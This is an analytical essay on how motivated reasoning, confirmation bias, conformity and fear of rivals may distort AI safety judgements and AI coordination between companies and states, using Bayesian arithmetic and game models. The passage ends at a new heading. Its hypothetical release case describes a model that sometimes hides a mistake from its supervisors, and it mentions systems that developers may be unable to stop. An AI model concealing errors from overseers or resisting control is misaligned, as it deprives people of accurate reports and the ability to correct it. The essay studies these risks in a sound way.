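# Bias, Fear and Status as Limits on AI Safety Research and International Coordination

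## What is claimed, and what would show it

AI safety researchers study how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. They work on alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the aims its developers intended, and they test finished systems for dangerous abilities. Some people in the field claim that human psychology hinders both this research and coordination on safety. They say that wishful thinking, worry about reputation and deference to colleagues lead researchers to misjudge evidence, so that they back weak projects or pass systems they should have held back. They also say that fear, pride and misread intentions keep AI companies and rival states, above all the United States and China, from agreeing on limits that would make all of them safer.

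The claims about research and coordination are separate, because governments could misread each other even if the research were excellent, or act on bad research even if they were clear-headed. Herd (2026), in *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, argues only for the claim about research, on the ground that biased thinking leaves people who study AI risk overconfident. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) made a version of the claim about coordination, applied to military technology in general. It argued that the nuclear arms race showed that fears of a rival can be overblown and costly, and that policy makers should allow for biases that make people see threats where none exist.

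Relatively few people make the decisions in question. Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose models and include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, choose what to train and when to release it. Safety researchers, many of them employed by those companies, judge the risks. Legislators decide what duties the companies have, and national security officials assess foreign rivals and advise on agreements with them. A working paper from the Hoover Institution (2026) describes two races, one between the two superpowers and one between about five companies ("perhaps just two—at most a dozen"). With so few decision-makers, an average across students or the general public may not describe them well.

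### The terms

A psychological distortion is a way of thinking or feeling that systematically leads people away from what the evidence and their own considered aims support. Systematic errors lean in the same direction, so they don't tend to cancel out across many judgements as random mistakes do.

Motivated reasoning is the unconscious handling of evidence so as to reach a conclusion one wants for reasons other than its truth. The standard account is *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), a review of experiments in social psychology. Kunda distinguishes accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer. On her account, people with directional goals search memory for facts and rules that would support the conclusion they want, build a justification they think would persuade a dispassionate observer,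 and accept the conclusion only if the justification holds up. This requirement limits the bias, so strong evidence often persuades people of a conclusion they don't want. They keep an "illusion of objectivity" (a phrase Kunda took from the psychologists Pyszczynski and Greenberg) because they don't notice that they searched only part of what they know, and that they would have found different material if they had wanted a different conclusion.

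Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour what one already believes when seeking, weighing or remembering evidence. Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, describes it as usually unwitting, and stresses that it also appears where people have no stake in the answer. In one experiment in Kunda's review, the question people were asked was enough to affect what they remembered. Subjects read an account of a person's behaviour and some days later judged whether that person would suit a job. They recalled more extraverted behaviour if the job was for an extravert, and more introverted behaviour if it was for an introvert. Kunda suggested that a wish may work in much the same way, by leading people to ask themselves whether the thing they want is true.

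Motivated reasoning is named for a cause and confirmation bias for a pattern. The two usually occur together because people tend to want their existing beliefs to be right. They can also favor opposite conclusions, as when someone expects bad news but hopes for good news.

Status concern means caring about one's rank or standing in the eyes of others, and companies and states can have it as well as people. Conformity means bringing what one says or believes into line with a group. People may conform because they honestly treat colleagues' opinions as some evidence, though when everyone does this, agreement grows without any new information (an information cascade). They may also conform by staying silent. In *Cognitive biases contributing to AI x-risk*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch recalls that as late as 2018 it was very hard to get academics to acknowledge jointly that AI might threaten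 human existence, which he attributes to "fear of looking weird". The silence of academics who privately took the risk seriously may well have distorted the beliefs of colleagues who read it as disagreement, even though the silent academics' own beliefs about AI were not distorted.

People may fear the technology, meaning what AI systems themselves might do, or fear a rival, meaning what a competing company or state will do if it gets ahead. The first fear favors caution and the second speed. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both understand that the most advanced AI is unsafe but press on, because each is more afraid of the other getting it first. Either fear is a distortion only when it is stronger or weaker than the evidence warrants.

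### One release decision, several explanations

Suppose a researcher at a frontier AI company has to judge whether its new model is safe to release. Most of her tests go well, but in a small share of trials in one test, the model hides a mistake from the people supervising it. She approves the release, and outside experts later say she should have refused.

In a case of motivated reasoning, the person signing off on a launch wants it to go ahead, so she looks for a design flaw in a test that went badly, finds one (most tests have one) and stops there. She would not have looked if the same test had gone well, yet she sincerely believes what she signed.

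Incentives could also lead her to sign without any error in her thinking. Suppose she estimates the risk correctly but signs because a delay would make her employer lose its lead and her lose a bonus, while most of the possible harm would fall on strangers. A course on cognitive bias would not change her decision, but different pay or legal liability for the company might.

A differing prior is harder to see from outside. A prior is the probability a person gives a claim before seeing a particular piece of evidence, and Bayes' rule states how the two should combine:

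odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of a test result if the model is unsafe, divided by the probability of the same result if it is safe. Suppose a bad result is three times as likely if the model is unsafe. A researcher who started at a 1 per cent chance that the model was unsafe should now be at about 3 per cent, and one who started at 25 per cent should be at 50. Both have updated correctly, yet one may reasonably sign off on the launch while the other refuses. Motivated reasoning distorts the ratio itself. A researcher who wants the launch calls this result nearly uninformative, but would have called an equally informative good result strong evidence of safety. Nickerson reports that people also often consider only half of the ratio, asking how well a result fits their favoured hypothesis but not how well it fits the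 alternative. If safe and unsafe models both pass a test 95 per cent of the time, the ratio for a pass is 1, so passing is not evidence that a model is safe.

Finally, the researcher might be lying when she writes that the model is safe, because she thinks it is dangerous. Nickerson gives the example of a defence attorney, who knowingly builds a one-sided case as part of the job. He concedes that deliberate and unwitting selection of evidence are hard to tell apart in practice, and a company's public statements about its own models plausibly contain some of both. It is also possible that the researcher is neither biased nor lying, and that the tests were too weak to show much.

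The categories also overlap. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) reports that money may itself trigger motivated reasoning, although some psychologists think it does so only when a person's self-image is involved. If money does trigger it, the bonus changes what the researcher believes as well as what she does, and removing the bonus would also remove the distortion. If she formed her prior over years of choosing congenial colleagues and reading, it is also partly a product of earlier motivated reasoning.

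Wishes and priors are hard to separate because people mostly want the things they already believe to be true. In the 1970s, critics objected that every experiment claimed to show wishful thinking could equally show people reasoning from their expectations. Part of Kunda's reply came from studies in which people argue for a position they do not hold and afterwards drift towards it. A tranquilliser that damped their physical arousal stopped the drift, which is hard to explain if only expectations were at work. Hutmacher and colleagues regard the basic effect as robust because it has appeared repeatedly across topics and designs, but they still consider separating wishes from priors an open problem in any particular case. They add that part of the dispute is about norms. One view is that a person with good grounds for a belief is entitled to check contrary findings harder, another is that a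 study's quality has nothing to do with whether the reader likes its result, and no experiment can settle which standard is right.

States' decisions can be sorted in the same way. Suppose American officials refuse an AI agreement with China. They might be overestimating the threat. An article in The Wire China, written during Donald Trump's second term, argued that China did not appear to be racing towards artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly human breadth of ability, although much of Washington assumed that it was. The officials might instead be reasoning from China's track record. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that China has consistently taken the benefits of trade agreements while escaping their obligations, and expects the same with AI rules. That is a prior, and it can be disputed on the facts without examining anyone's psychology. Or the officials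 might be repeating what interested parties told them. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the race story to technology companies that promoted it in advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that talk of a race deepens mistrust between the two countries, and it would do so whichever of these explanations is correct.

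### Three questions

A test of the claim has to answer three questions. Is the distortion present in the researchers, executives, legislators and officials concerned, rather than just in people in general? Does it change what they decide? Does it limit the outcome more than incentives, real uncertainty or lack of technical knowledge do?

Suppose the evidence supports a 10 per cent chance of a serious failure, but the researcher's wish for a launch has lowered her estimate to 5 per cent. This is a large distortion, but it changes nothing if her company releases any model with an estimated risk under 20 per cent, because an undistorted estimate would have led to the same release. If the limit is 7 per cent, the distortion causes the company to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

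Her bias may still have little effect on the outcome. A competitor might release an equally risky model the following week, so that the public faces much the same danger whether or not she signs. Competition would then be the bottleneck, the factor whose removal, with all else fixed, would improve the outcome most. Or the failure that eventually does the damage might be of a kind no existing test can detect, so that a perfectly impartial researcher would have missed it too. The bottleneck would then be missing technical knowledge. Showing that she is biased, even severely, does not rule out either possibility.

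When two obstacles are each enough to block a good outcome, the bottleneck test makes both look unimportant, because removing only one achieves nothing. A company that gets good tests, for example, may find that its staff explain the results away. Distortion could therefore matter little now but a great deal later, and a study that varies one factor at a time would miss this.

Kunda similarly distinguished belief from action. She argued that flattering illusions may be harmless, even healthy, when nothing important depends on them, but become dangerous when they guide decisions. Her example was a person who plays down the early symptoms of skin cancer.

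### Why AI may be a hard case

Lack of feedback is one reason to expect more distortion here than elsewhere. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded in 2009 that experts' intuition is reliable only where the environment has stable regularities and the expert has had enough practice with rapid, clear feedback. Chess and firefighting meet these conditions, but long-range political forecasting does not. Herd holds that broad questions about AI risk clearly fail them too. That seems right for the largest questions, such as whether a future system would resist human control, but less obviously so for narrow ones, such as whether a model will help a user write malicious code, which a test can answer the same day. Ambiguity is another reason to expect distortion, as Hutmacher and colleagues note that motivated reasoning seems most common when information is open to interpretation.

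The stakes are large, which could improve or worsen a researcher's judgement. In experiments that Kunda reviewed, subjects who expected to justify their judgements to others relied less on first impressions and on arbitrary starting numbers. This happened only when they knew before seeing the evidence that they would have to justify themselves, and in one study the extra effort made their judgements worse because they gave weight to irrelevant details. High stakes should therefore help a researcher who wants the right answer and knows early on that she will have to defend it, but not one who mainly wants a particular answer.

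The researcher in the example is also paid by the company whose product she assesses, may own shares in it, and eats lunch with the people who built it. Critch adds the more mundane worry that repeated exposure to almost anything makes people like it better, so months of work with a model could by themselves make it feel safe.

Bias can also push people towards alarm. Herd allows that the motive may be hope for a bright future, or equally an attachment to a theory, a group or an identity as someone willing to face doom. A researcher who has built her name on warnings has a directional goal too, and she will not look for the design flaw in the one bad test. Critch, in text he drafted in 2018, acknowledged that overestimating the risk would deprive the world of the technology's benefits, but he did not think such overestimates were holding AI development back, since its researchers were well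 funded and generally optimistic. Governments can also err in either direction. A government that fears its rival may mistake ordinary research for an arms programme, while one that badly wants a treaty may explain away signs that the other side is cheating.

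## Arguments that biased thinking holds back AI safety research

The case that bias holds back AI safety research rests mostly on experiments with ordinary people, often students, whose results writers on AI extend to researchers and developers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who was among the first to argue that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, made an early and influential version of this case in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008). He reasoned that hardly anyone wants to destroy the world, so if people do destroy it, they will probably do so by mistake. The mistakes people predictably make therefore matter a great deal.

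Yudkowsky argued that expertise offers little protection against bias. In one study he cites, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range that was supposed to have a 50 per cent chance of containing the answer, and none of the seven ranges contained it. In another, doctors examined patients with a cough. Of the patients they gave an average 88 per cent chance of having pneumonia, fewer than 20 per cent had it. Large cash rewards did not reliably remove such errors either, and he concluded that people "do not become any smarter, just because the survival of humankind is at stake".

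The argument that such biases extend to AI rests partly on how feelings affect judgments of risk. When experimenters told people that a technology such as nuclear power had larger benefits, people also judged it less risky, although the information had no bearing on risk. Someone who expects large benefits from AI might underrate its dangers in the same way. Yudkowsky gives himself as an example. When he began thinking about future technologies, he expected the largest benefits from AI and felt no anxiety about it. After much more detailed work, his view of the benefits had barely changed, but AI had gone from the least of his worries to one of the greatest. This is one person's recollection, and new arguments could have changed his mind regardless of his initial feelings.

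Yudkowsky conceded that nobody had yet run experiments on how people think about human extinction. Later research also casts doubt on one of his claims. He warned that people who are good at spotting flaws in arguments may change their minds more slowly than others, because they apply the skill only to arguments they dislike. *Bayesian or biased?* compared subjects' beliefs after they read political information with the beliefs that Bayes' rule would give. Subjects who did better on a test of analytic thinking came closer to Bayes' rule, and there was little sign that analytic skill made political bias worse. This is mildly good news about AI researchers, if the result carries over from politics to their field.

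Critch drafted a narrower list of biases in 2018 for a research agenda on AI and human survival. A prospective coauthor had it taken out, worried that academic AI researchers would not know enough cognitive science to follow it. Critch picked biases that had held up when many other psychology findings failed to replicate, and he tied them to two specific mistakes.

A team might deploy a system without realising that nobody will be able to stop it. Critch thought the illusion of control could contribute to this, since people tend to overrate their chance of success at things they feel in charge of. Critch thought scope insensitivity could also contribute, since people's gut reactions don't grow in proportion to what is at stake. In an experiment that Yudkowsky describes, people were willing to pay about $80 to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, and $88 to save 200,000.

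Or the team might know how powerful its system is but overestimate how well the system's aims fit with human survival. Here Critch worried that escalation of commitment, the habit of putting more into a failing plan because one has already put so much in, could keep developers working on a design they should drop. He added mere exposure (the liking that comes with familiarity) and optimism bias (people's tendency to think they are less likely than their peers to suffer misfortunes such as cancer or divorce).

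Of these biases, escalation of commitment fits the case well, because researchers have documented it in software teams. Optimism bias fits less well, since the experiments measure how people compare themselves with their peers, and an AI catastrophe would kill the peers too. Critch answers that developers may think their own system is safer than other people's. He also says that scope insensitivity could lead to overestimates as easily as underestimates.

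Critch expects these biases to do damage where there is no developed science for judging whether a system is controllable or aligned, because developers then have to interpret their results by intuition. On this account, a bad release comes from ignorance and bias together, since developers have to guess and their biases determine which way they guess. A reliable test would remove most of this room for bias, unless the developers explained its results away.

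### Ideas that make the work easier to live with

While Yudkowsky and Critch wrote about errors in individual thinking, Kulveit (2025) asks in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* why some ideas spread through a whole community. Successionism is the view that AI replacing humanity would be good, heroic or at least inevitable. Kulveit thinks this view is false and dangerous, but sets aside the question of whether it is true to explain why it appeals to people.

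Kulveit's explanation starts with people who build AI. Most of them know the basic arguments that it could be disastrous, but they are speeding it up anyway, and they want to think of themselves as good. This combination is uncomfortable. As people try out ideas and pass them on, those that relieve the discomfort tend to spread whether or not they are true, without anyone designing them as propaganda. Kulveit expects the pressure toward such ideas to be strongest on those closest to the work. He adds other sources of it, including sadness about humans becoming obsolete and fear of ending up on the wrong side of history.

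Successionism is fairly rare, so it can't explain much about how most safety research goes. Kulveit mentions some more common beliefs that relieve the same tension: that it is better for the good guys to build powerful AI, that one has to be close to the work to make it safe, or that the risk isn't so high. These matter more here because they could affect where safety researchers take jobs and how they interpret worrying test results. But any of them might be correct, and a comforting belief would also spread if it were correct. Kulveit gives no measurements that would distinguish correct beliefs from merely comforting ones.

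The desire for comfort can also bias people toward high estimates of the risk. One reader of the essay wondered whether his own very high estimate was the comfortable belief, because further bad news no longer hurt much and, if disaster was nearly certain anyway, his failure to do enough would not be the cause.

### How small biases could add up

Unlike these writers, Herd tries to say how large the total effect might be. He worked on a US government programme on bias in intelligence analysis before he moved to alignment. He accepts that most biases look modest in the laboratory, often around 10 per cent. But he argues that small distortions in the same direction multiply, because thinking about a complicated question has several stages, each of which feeds the next.

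He writes each bias as a Bayes factor, another name for the likelihood ratio. A bias of 1.1 therefore inflates the odds on the favoured conclusion by 10 per cent, as if the person had seen a little evidence that doesn't exist. His figures for someone careful to look at all the evidence, which he calls a caricature of the average scientist, are these:

| Stage | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing how to frame the question | 1.25 | A guess |
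| Selecting evidence | 1.1 | A guess, on the assumption that careful people read both sides about equally |
| Evaluating evidence | 1.12 | Experiments in which people typically rated welcome evidence 8 to 16 per cent higher |
| Remembering evidence | 1.1 | Experiments that range from 10 per cent better memory for welcome evidence to no effect or the reverse |

Multiplied together, these give

1.25 × 1.1 × 1.12 × 1.1 ≈ 1.69

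Herd then applies the four factors again to account for social influence. The researcher relies on people she respects, they have biases of their own, and she probably came to respect them partly because they agree with her. Squaring 1.69 gives about 2.86, the figure in his table.

The biases won't all push the same way, so he reduces the total using a guessed correlation of 0.7. His explanation describes this as multiplying the total by 0.7, which would give 2.00, but his spreadsheet evidently scales only the part above 1:

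1 + 0.7 × 1.86 = 2.30

If an unbiased reading of the evidence would put a claim at even odds, the biased reader puts it at 2.30 to 1. This is a probability of 2.30 / 3.30, or just under 70 per cent, which appears in the table as 0.69. With other inputs, the same calculation raises 50 per cent to 58 per cent for someone who works very hard against bias, 86 per cent for a typical study participant, and 97 per cent for a motivated person in an echo chamber.

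A shift like that could change a decision. Suppose the researcher whose evidence supported a 10 per cent risk of serious failure works at a company that releases models only when the estimated risk is below 7 per cent. If her wish for a launch lowers her estimate of the odds of failure by a factor of 2.30, she will put the risk at 4.6 per cent, and the company will release a model that it should have held back.

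But most of the shift comes from guesses. Herd calls the framing factor a "pure wild guess", and the social doubling is, in his words, a very rough estimate. Without them the product is

1.1 × 1.12 × 1.1 ≈ 1.36

which the adjustment for correlation cuts to 1.25. Even odds then become about 56 per cent instead of 70. The researcher would put her 10 per cent risk at about 8 per cent, and the company would hold the model back. Even 1.36 is partly guesswork, since the selection factor for careful people doesn't come from a measurement and some memory experiments found no bias. The evaluation factor on its own would move 50 per cent only to 53.

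A guess isn't evidence that the effect is zero, and Herd has a reason to think that framing matters. He compares two well-known estimates of the risk from AI. Joe Carlsmith listed six things that must all happen for a catastrophe, gave each a probability and multiplied them to get about 5 per cent, which he later raised to 10. Nate Soares listed conditions that must all hold for things to go well, doubted each of them, and put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent. Herd says he can make both methods agree with his own estimate only with effort, and that otherwise each would lead him towards its author's conclusion.

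Herd's own figures cannot explain a gap this large, though. Estimates of 5 and 90 per cent are odds of 1 to 19 and 9 to 1, which differ by a factor of 171. If Carlsmith and Soares were each as biased as Herd's average scientist, but in opposite directions, their odds would differ by a factor of 2.30 × 2.30, or about 5. Either the effect of framing is much larger than Herd allows for, or the two mostly disagree about AI. The second seems at least as likely, since both argue at length for the separate steps.

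Herd's treatment of reading habits is also weak. A meta-analysis by Hart and colleagues found that people offered a choice of articles favour those that agree with them by about 1.9 to 1. Herd uses 1.9 as the Bayes factor for selecting evidence in his model of a typical study participant, but the ratio of articles she reads on each side does not determine how far her odds should move. That depends on how many more she reads for her view than against it, and on how strong each one is. Suppose she reads 19 articles for her view and 10 against, and each multiplies the odds by 1.1 in its own direction. The nine extra articles shift her odds by a factor of 1.1⁹, or about 2.4. If each article carries a factor of 1.5 instead, the shift is about 38. If she reads only two for and one against, the shift is just the factor for one article, 1.1 or 1.5. She could also correct for her own choices, since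 she knew from the titles which side most of the articles would take. Finding an argument for her view in an article she picked for that reason should hardly move her. Herd doubts that the figure suits experts, who have usually seen all the main arguments and select mainly by deciding which to take seriously.

The figure for evaluating evidence has a similar problem, though the error may go the other way. Suppose the evidence on each side of a question would, taken alone, multiply the odds by 1,000. An unbiased reader ends where she began, because the two sides cancel. A reader who gives her own side 12 per cent more weight (on a logarithmic scale, where independent evidence adds up) multiplies the odds in its favour by 1,000 to the power 0.12, or about 2.3. That one bias would have as large an effect as Herd's eight factors combined. With evidence of only 2 to 1 on each side, the same bias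 gives a factor of less than 1.1. A slight bias therefore does the most harm when there is a lot of conflicting evidence, which a fixed factor can't capture.

Strong evidence can outweigh this bias. If the evidence runs 1,000 to 1 against what someone wants to believe, multiplying the odds by 2.30 raises her probability from about 0.1 per cent to 0.2, and she still rejects the claim. A reader who discounts every unwelcome result takes longer to change her mind. Ten independent results of 3 to 1 against her view should together put the odds at roughly 59,000 to 1 against it. If she treats each as only 1.5 to 1, she ends at about 58 to 1, which still makes her nearly certain that the view is wrong. She can resist forever only by treating unwelcome results as worthless, and Kunda's evidence suggests that most people can't keep that up against good evidence. So the bias lasts where strong results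 don't arrive. In AI safety, it therefore matters more for choosing a research programme or forecasting how a future system will behave than for interpreting a test with a clear answer.

Herd's total may be too high, because multiplying the stages assumes that they are separate. In the Taber and Lodge experiment he relies on, people recalled objections to unwelcome arguments while judging them harshly. The measured bias in evaluation therefore already includes some bias in memory, which the model counts twice. The total may also be too low, because Herd leaves out information cascades, which he suspects are large. To check the overall size, he cites polls, such as one that found a 57-point gap between Republicans and Democrats on whether the 2020 election was stolen. But such polls measure how many people accept a claim, while the model estimates how sure one person is. Herd stands by the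 compounding and invites others to replace his numbers. Some compounding is plausible, but nobody has measured how much there is among AI researchers.

The direction of the biases also matters, and Herd expects them to push different people in different directions. If the evidence warrants an estimate of 50 per cent, and half the field says 70 while the other half says 30, the average is still right. The harm is that people can't agree and each back their own approach too hard. That may not be so bad for research, because a field of stubborn people tries more approaches than one in which everyone shares the same estimate. Bias is worse when a single team has to approve a release and everyone on it leans the same way.

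### Why biased and unbiased people can look the same

A more basic problem is that people's reactions to evidence may not reveal these biases. Little (2021), in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, shows that in a standard model of motivated reasoning, for every motivated person there is a different prior that would lead an unmotivated person to exactly the same beliefs, whatever the evidence. Herd discusses the proof as it appears in a 2025 article by Little.

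Suppose Anna starts at even odds that a model is safe, but her wish for it to be safe doubles whatever odds the evidence supports. Ben has no such wish and starts at 2 to 1 in favor of safety. A good test result triples the odds of safety, and a bad one divides them by three.

| | Anna (has a wish) | Ben (has a different prior) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 1 × 2 = 2, or 67% | 2, or 67% |
| After a good result | 1 × 3 × 2 = 6, or 86% | 2 × 3 = 6, or 86% |
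| After a bad result | 1 × ⅓ × 2 = ⅔, or 40% | 2 × ⅓ = ⅔, or 40% |

Asking them for their opinions beforehand doesn't help, because Anna's wish has already affected hers. More tests don't help either, because the two will keep matching. Little concludes that comparing how people with different loyalties or priors respond to information can't reveal motivated reasoning.

Herd's model has this form. The average scientist in it multiplies the odds by 2.30, and so looks the same as an unbiased person who started at odds of 2.30 to 1. If alignment researchers behaved as the model predicts, a sceptic could attribute all of their behaviour to honest differences in their starting odds.

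The match no longer holds if the wish changes how a person treats different results. Suppose Clara starts at even odds, counts a good result in full and dismisses a bad one as a flaw in the test. She will end at 75 per cent after the good result and 50 after the bad one. No single prior produces both figures if the test works as described. She could also work out in advance that testing can only raise her confidence or leave it unchanged. That should worry her, because a sound reasoner never expects a test to move her confidence in a known direction. But to detect this bias, an observer needs to know how she would have treated both results, and a real release usually provides only one.

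Researchers can also test whether reasoning is biased by changing the order of the evidence. Under Bayes' rule, the order doesn't affect the final belief. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, vary when people learn which party's figures endorse a ballot proposition. If learning this early changes how people treat the rest of the information, and therefore their final beliefs, different priors alone can't explain the change.

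Herd accepts the result but thinks it does limited damage. He points to a handful of experiments that do separate wishes from priors, and judges that much, but not all, of the measured effect is motivated. He also argues that the cause doesn't much matter, because people should be less sure of their views either way. Equally able people often hold different priors because they happened to read different things and meet different people first, and it is not very rational for each of them to assume they were the lucky one.

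This reply is fair if the aim is to make people less confident, but it changes the claim, because having an unlucky starting point is different from wishing something were true. As Herd admits, the two also call for different treatment. A person with an odd prior needs more evidence, while a person who dreads the conclusion may need it to become less frightening. Some people who differ from their colleagues may also be right to stay confident. Herd agreed with a reader on this point, but he thinks people claim to be such exceptions much more often than they are, and that overconfidence is likely precisely where experts disagree.

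### Explaining opponents instead of answering them

The main complaint about Kulveit's essay is that anyone can use its arguments against anyone else. The AI researcher Richard Ngo commented that it is bad form to analyse opponents' psychology before answering what they say. He thought one could write much the same essay about belief in AI risk, and saw Kulveit's as a new weapon for one side of a dispute.

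Kulveit replied that he had similar worries about the spread of belief in doom, and agreed that he could have used several examples. He defended choosing successionism by saying that almost no philosophers endorse it and that competent ones see clear mistakes in the arguments for it, so its popularity needs some other explanation. But that defence depends on the arguments being bad, and a reader who disagrees that they are bad has no reason to accept the psychological explanation.

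Yudkowsky gave much the same warning in 2008. He advised anyone who suspects a psychological error to start with the factual errors it has caused, and asked: "If there are no factual errors, then what matters the psychology?" He thought it better to know about biases, but warned that people who look for them only in their opponents become worse at changing their own minds. Herd largely avoids this problem by not saying which side is biased, but his argument then doesn't help readers decide who is right.

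Knowing about bias is still useful to people who can't check an argument themselves. A minister who can't follow the technical case for a model's safety has to rely on the judgement of the people who made it, and especially to trust that they looked as hard for mistakes in good results as in bad ones. Evidence that they probably didn't is a reason for the minister to trust them less, but not a reason for an engineer who can read the test results to ignore those results. Yudkowsky doubted that an expert on bias who couldn't read the equations could usefully check the work of physicists who knew nothing about bias, and thought one person should have both skills.

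## When misperception, rather than incentives, prevents an agreement

Biased thinking could also keep companies or governments from agreeing on limits to AI. But people can fail to agree even when they judge everything correctly, and clearer thinking would not help in those cases. Scholars of war have long tried to distinguish these two kinds of failure, and much of their reasoning applies to AI developers.

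### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) contrasts this with ordinary life, where people can put bars on their windows without alarming anyone except burglars. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also threaten Germany's colonies and trade, and no higher authority could guarantee that it wouldn't. Germany therefore had a reason to build warships even if Britain meant no harm.

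Misperception can turn the security dilemma into a spiral. Leaders who think their own peaceful aims are obvious conclude that a rival who arms in response must be planning an attack. In 1949 Dean Acheson, the US Secretary of State, agreed with a senator that only a country contemplating aggression had cause to fear the NATO treaty. This view ignored the possibility that the Soviet Union objected because it was afraid. Jervis argues that if two states are content with the status quo but neither understands the dilemma, they will very likely end up in more conflict than their situation requires.

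The opposite mistake is to treat an aggressor as if it were merely insecure. British leaders in the 1930s believed Hitler wanted to settle limited grievances, and they followed a policy that might have worked with a defensive Germany. Political scientists' spiral and deterrence models of war rest on opposite misperceptions, according to a course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare. Correcting a misperception doesn't always bring peace. In *War and Misperception* (1988), Jervis argued that if Britain and France had understood Hitler, they would have fought him much earlier, when they could have won more easily.

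Fear of loss and hope of gain can produce the same hostile acts, as Jervis (2001) points out in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*. A government can therefore rarely tell from a rival's behaviour which motive is behind it, and may respond to the wrong one. Jervis expected scholars to go on disagreeing about the Cold War even with the archives open. He also describes "deep" security dilemmas, which better understanding would not resolve. If each side feels safe only with the larger army, they can't both feel safe. The same would be true if American and Chinese officials each felt safe only with a lead in AI, even if each knew that the other was acting out of fear.

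A spiral can also start without a mistake. Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* describes a separate type in which a state protects itself with measures it knows will threaten others.

### Why states that judge correctly can still fail to agree

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) asked how leaders who make no mistakes could end up at war. War is costly, so some settlement should normally leave both sides better off than fighting. Suppose two states dispute $100, and each can pay $20 to fight for a 50 per cent chance of winning all of it. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both should prefer any split that gives each more than $30. Fearon found two convincing reasons why rational states might miss such a settlement.

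States may fail to reach an agreement because they have private information and a motive to misrepresent it. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win a war, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about even. Japan had better intelligence on the Russian forces and knew how far its own army had improved. If the Russians had known this, they might have made concessions. But they had no reason to believe Japanese claims of strength, and Japan could not explain how it planned to win without making victory less likely.

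States may also be unable to commit credibly to a deal. Fearon imagines two gunslingers in a place with no effective sheriff. Each prefers peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back, so neither can trust a truce. Shifts in power create a similar problem. A declining state may attack a rising one because it fears the terms it will have to accept later, when the rising state can't credibly promise not to use its future strength. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of war as one state approaches superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

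Fearon suggested that limits on people's reasoning might explain mistaken military confidence better than secrets do. Rational leaders who meet unexpectedly firm resistance should sometimes infer that the rival is stronger than they thought, and lower their estimate of their own odds of victory. Fearon knew of no clear case of leaders doing so in a crisis.

### One game, with and without mistakes

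A simple game shows when misperception prevents an agreement. Two AI developers each choose either to race or to pace, which means going slowly enough to do thorough safety work. If either races, the added chance of a disaster lowers each developer's expected payoff by 2.

| What happens | Payoff before counting danger | True payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 4 | 4 |
| This developer races alone | 5 | 3 |
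| This developer paces alone | 0 | −2 |
| Both race | 2 | 0 |

Let p be the chance that the rival paces. Pacing is worth 4p − 2(1 − p), or 6p − 2, and racing is worth 3p. Pacing is better if 6p − 2 > 3p, or p > 2/3.

The true payoffs have the same order as in the Stag Hunt, a game that Jervis takes from Rousseau. Hunters catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to chase a rabbit. Everyone prefers the stag, yet a hunter who expects others to leave should leave too.

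Undue fear of the rival can therefore prevent the outcome that both developers like best. If the rival will pace with a probability of 80 per cent, pacing is worth 2.8 and racing 2.4. But a developer who believes the probability is only 50 per cent values pacing at 1 and racing at 1.5, and so races. If the rival sees this coming, it will race too, and both end up with 0 instead of 4. Each is then right to expect the other to race, so an observer who looked only at that stage would find no misperception and might wrongly conclude that fear had played no part.

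Fearon doubted two states would get stuck in a Stag Hunt, because they could talk. Talk should help here, since a developer that convinces its rival it will pace then does best by actually pacing. But a developer that intends to race also gains if its rival paces (3 instead of 0), so it would promise to pace too. Inspections would be more convincing than promises, and Jervis thought they could ease the dilemma when each side is ready to cooperate if it expects the other to.

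Ignoring the danger does more damage than fearing the rival. A developer who leaves out the expected loss thinks racing yields 5 rather than 4 if the rival holds back, and 2 rather than 0 if the rival races, so it races either way. It is then playing a Prisoner's Dilemma, and trusting the rival more would not change its choice. One such developer is enough to make both race, because a rival who sees the danger and expects the other to race gets −2 by holding back and 0 by racing.

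Smaller errors about the danger change how much trust a developer needs. If the expected loss is d, pacing is best when

p > 2 / (d + 1)

With a loss of 2, this gives the 67 per cent above. If a developer's wish to launch lowers its estimate of the loss to 1.5, it will pace only if it is more than 80 per cent sure that its rival will too. If it estimates the loss at 5, it needs to be only 33 per cent sure.

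If the loss is below 1, the required trust exceeds 100 per cent, and racing is best even for developers who have no misperceptions. With a loss of 0.5, a developer gets 4.5 from racing alone, 4 if both pace, 1.5 if both race, and −0.5 from pacing alone. Both therefore race and get 1.5, although both could have had 4. Debiasing can't help them, and it could even hurt, because two developers who wrongly thought the loss was 2, and trusted each other enough, would both pace and get 4. A penalty would help. A fine of 1 for racing would make pacing best for any developer more than 2/3 sure that the rival will pace, and a fine above 2 would make pacing best whatever the rival did.

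The loss in this game includes only what the developer would lose, so it could be below 1 even if the public expected to lose far more.

### A race between teams that make no mistakes

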